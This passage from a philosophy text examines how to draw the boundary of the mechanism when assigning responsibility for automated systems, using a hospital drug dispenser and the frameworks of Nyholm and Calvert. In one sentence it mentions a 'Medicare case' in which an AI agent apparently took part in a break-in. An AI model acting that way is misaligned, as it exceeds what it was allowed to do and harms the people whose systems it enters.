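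Veluwenkamp argues that if tracking is to help us decide who is responsible, as its defenders maintain, then reasons must be agent-relative, which means that a fact can give one person a reason that it doesn't give to others. Many versions of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends on their results, hold instead that normative reasons are the same for everyone. If the patient's allergy is equally a reason for everybody to withhold the drug, then a dispenser on the ward that responds to it responds to the reasons of the pharmacist, the committee and a stranger in the street. Its responsiveness then doesn't help us find out who controls it. The list of parts wouldn't distinguish the committee from the stranger either, because it would exclude both.

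Reasons may also fail to settle what to do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that such cases are a problem for both tracking and tracing. For example, a strong painkiller might relieve a dying patient's pain but leave her too drowsy to talk to her family. One careful pharmacist might hold the order and another release it, without either having overlooked anything. An investigator who varies the reasons to see whether the outcome changes should therefore use reasons that clearly favour one answer, such as an allergy.

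### One night and the same kind of mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza ask what the same kind of mechanism would have done if the reasons had been different, whereas Craver and colleagues offer their account only for particular events. A list of what took part in one release doesn't by itself show what would count as the same mechanism on another night.

The gap causes trouble when we apply the test. On the night of the harmful release, the order passed through the queue, the learned model, the pharmacist and the cabinet. Suppose instead that a nurse had seen the order, remembered the patient's allergy and phoned the pharmacist, who withheld the dose. The list of parts for that night would also include the nurse and her call. If two nights had the same mechanism only when their lists matched exactly, the mechanism behind the harmful release could never respond to a phone call. Reasons usually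 reach people through somebody or something, so hardly any mechanism would respond to a reason that didn't arise on the night itself. Michael McKenna raises a similar worry about neural detail, since noticing a new reason already changes the brain.

Baumgartner and Casini give reason to doubt the restriction to single events. They point out that the tools behind the 2021 experiments belong to a tradition that studies variables, while Craver and colleagues explain betweenness through processes that connect particular events. Whether the pharmacist presses hold is a variable that can differ from one order to the next, and evidence about it comes from many orders. Nobody can stop her from pressing hold on a night that is over. If the tests already depend on comparing similar nights, an inquiry has to decide which nights are similar enough, whatever it concludes about the night it is investigating.

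One workable rule is to hold fixed the parts on the list, the connections between them and the conditions that somebody at the hospital set, and to treat everything else as input if it can change the outcome only through those parts. The nurse's call counts as input because it would make no difference to the dose without the pharmacist. The mechanism on the imagined night is therefore of the same kind, and it responds. If the hospital's director had come down and pulled out the plug, the dose would have stopped even without the pharmacist. That is a different mechanism, so the director's possible intervention is no evidence that the mechanism behind the actual release responds to reasons.

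The rule agrees with Fischer and Ravizza's verdict on Black and Jones. Because Black does nothing, he isn't part of what produced Jones's action, and if he had stepped in, he would have bypassed Jones's deliberation.

But the rule gives a designer no credit for a good backup when it isn't used. Suppose the cabinet has an emergency override that starts only when the pharmacist's screen fails. On a night when the screen works, the override isn't a component, so its ability to stop a dose doesn't make that night's mechanism more responsive. This seems right for judging one release. A hospital deciding whether to keep the dispenser, though, will want to know how the ward handles orders over a year, including during screen failures, and the override will sometimes be part of that longer process.

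How much a mechanism can change before it counts as a different kind also depends on the question. If a hospital wants to know whether its procedures respond to danger, the ward may still work in the same way after a colleague replaces the pharmacist. If the question is whether this pharmacist is responsible, the replacement matters a great deal, because Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to be her own. The same question arises for software when engineers retrain the learned model or managers raise its threshold from 50 to 70. After such a change, a test on last month's version is weak evidence about a release this month.

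Kaiser observed that realism about biological kinds is heavily contested, and kinds of ward procedure are unlikely to be better defined. An inquiry can't avoid this choice, but it can limit the damage by publishing in advance which changes it will treat as leaving the mechanism the same. The theory of control gives some guidance. What a person can see, what she can stop and how long she has to decide affect her ability to respond to reasons, so the inquiry should hold these fixed, while details such as the colour of the cabinet can vary.

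### What a boundary is good for

Whether a release counts as responsive to reasons depends heavily on what we hold fixed. If we hold nothing fixed, almost any release is responsive, because somebody could always have told the director. No release is responsive if we hold everything fixed, including what each person noticed and thought. The constitutive relevance tests give an inquiry a principled position between these extremes, which is to hold the parts of the mechanism fixed. For an unflagged order in design B, those parts are the queue, the software and the cabinet. If we keep them as they are and change the notes from harmless to alarming, the dose still goes out every time. For the same order in design A, the mechanism also includes the pharmacist, who, on the figures above, stops the dose in about three cases out of four.

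The tests also make it harder to draw the mechanism's boundary to suit one party. After a harmful unflagged release in design B, the software supplier might describe its product as part of a larger system in which a pharmacist makes the final decision. That is true of flagged orders, but the harmful order never reached her, and an engineer can show this from the records without settling who is to blame. In design A, the pharmacist might say that "the computer released it", but the inquiry could answer that the order was on her screen with the notes open and the hold button working.

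Companies have drawn such boundaries in practice. Nyholm compares two crashes from 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google said, "We clearly bear some responsibility." In May, a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had failed to spot, killing the man in the car. Tesla stated that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Whether he was part of the mechanism behind the crash depends on whether he could have seen the truck or received a warning, and whether braking would then have prevented the collision. Tesla's statement describes a role that the company assigned to its customers and establishes neither point.

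A fair objection is that none of this requires a special relation between parts and wholes. Baumgartner and Casini argue that on the 2021 account constitutive explanation is a kind of causal explanation. If they are right, investigators could use the standard methods for finding causal routes without considering constitution. Fischer and Ravizza's mechanism is the process that leads to an action, so a causal route from the order to the release would still be the right sort of thing to hold fixed. The new mechanists would then mainly contribute the requirement to state where the process starts and ends before looking for its parts.

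The requirement doesn't make the result neutral. The earlier complaint was that the choice of start condition decides who can come under suspicion, and the choice of which nights count as similar can be abused in the same way. A supplier could insist that the mechanism includes a fully staffed pharmacy because its contract assumed one. The inquiry can reject this by checking who was on duty that night. It is harder to reject a proposal to judge the product over a whole year in which the pharmacy was usually fully staffed, because how the product performs over a year is a reasonable question, although a different one.

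### Other ways of drawing the line

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers a framework for any autonomous system. It breaks the system into generic components and subsystems and matches these to people, organisations and processes at different distances from the technology. Calvert built it by comparing work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare. He finds it striking that Jonathan Kwik's earlier framework for weapons includes no human agent except the operator, since many other people can influence such a weapon in practice. He finds a wider group in research on automated driving, where designers, regulators and society as a whole can exert control by changing the rules or the vehicle, while the driver exerts control on the road.

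This approach is better than constitutive relevance at finding people whom tracing might reach. The manager who chose design B and the committee that set the maximum doses would both have a place on a scale of proximity, although neither is a component of the mechanism behind any release. A designer needs to consider such people before any accident has happened. However, the approach covers so much that an experiment can't hold all of it fixed. We could keep the pharmacist's screen unchanged but not society, and trying to would teach us nothing about the dispenser. A hospital could sensibly use a framework like Calvert's to list the candidates and then test which of them took part in a particular release.

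Calvert also reviews three control policies by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, which show how much the human role can vary even in supervised systems. In "boxed" autonomy, a person confines the weapon to a limited field of operation. In "denied" autonomy, a person controls every critical event. In "supervised" autonomy, people watch throughout and intervene when necessary. The person who confines the weapon is outside the process that leads to an attack, like the manager who sets the threshold. The person who controls every critical event is clearly a component. Whether a supervisor is a component has to be tested case by case, for the same reasons as with the pharmacist who read a flag and did nothing.

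Another option is to draw the line around an organisation, so that the mechanism includes whatever the hospital owns and whomever it employs. The advantages are that everybody can know this boundary before anything goes wrong, and that it leads to a body that can pay compensation and change the procedure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves hold that whether we can hold someone responsible depends partly on that person's position in a recognised system of legal and social duties.

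An organisational boundary is a poor guide to control, however, because either can change without the other. Suppose the hospital transfers its pharmacy to an agency that employs the same pharmacist at the same desk. The organisational boundary changes, but the cabinet still withholds 95 dangerous doses in design A. If the hospital instead keeps its pharmacist and changes from design A to design B, the boundary stays the same and the number of doses withheld drops to 80. Although contracts are good evidence of who had which duties, an inquiry has to look at what the pharmacist could read and stop to learn whether the system could respond to a warning in the notes.

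Nyholm avoids the problem of the mechanism's boundary by starting from the relation between machines and people. He says many writers treat automated cars and weapons as if they acted on their own, and then worry that nobody is responsible for the harm. He agrees that such machines pursue goals and follow rules, but notes that people set the goals, watch the performance and can stop or change the machine. He compares this with a small child raking leaves at a parent's request. The child does most of the raking, while the parent decides its purpose and steps in if it goes badly. On this view, an automated system collaborates with people who have authority over it, so the difficult question is usually which of those people is most responsible.

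Nyholm suggests a set of questions for finding out. The table applies them to the dispenser.

| Nyholm's question | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the system? | The pharmacist | The pharmacist for flagged orders, nobody at the time for the others |
| Who can start or stop it? | Doctors start it, and the pharmacist can stop any order | Doctors start it, and the pharmacist can stop flagged orders |
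| Whose preferences does it follow? | Those of the committee that set the limits and the engineers who trained the model | The same |
| Who is best placed to observe it? | The pharmacist, who sees every order | Managers, who can compare the records afterwards |
| Who understands roughly how it works? | The engineers, and perhaps the managers | The same |

The answers point to several different people, and Nyholm doesn't claim to rank them. He adds that ownership and roles matter too, because many responsibilities don't depend on direct control. His approach handles supervisors who do nothing better than constitutive relevance does. A parent who ignores a child's dangerous game is answerable because supervising was the parent's job, whether or not the game affected the parent. The absent pharmacist, who isn't a component of the mechanism behind the release, might be answerable on the same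 grounds if she left her desk without good reason.

Nyholm's account also covers supervision from a distance. If a car company monitors its vehicles and updates their software to fit its own judgement of good driving, he regards the engineers as central parties to the collaboration even when they are far from the cars. By this reasoning, the OpenAI engineers who trained and corrected the agent in the Medicare case could be among its supervisors, although published accounts don't describe any of them taking part in the break-in.

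But he limits the account to technology that people can control and can update or at least stop, and he allows that real responsibility gaps may open where people have lost control. To apply the account, we have to know whether a supervisor could have stopped the system on the occasion in question. A job title isn't enough to establish this, since the pharmacist in design B has the title of supervisor for all 100 dangerous orders but a working button for only 80 of them.
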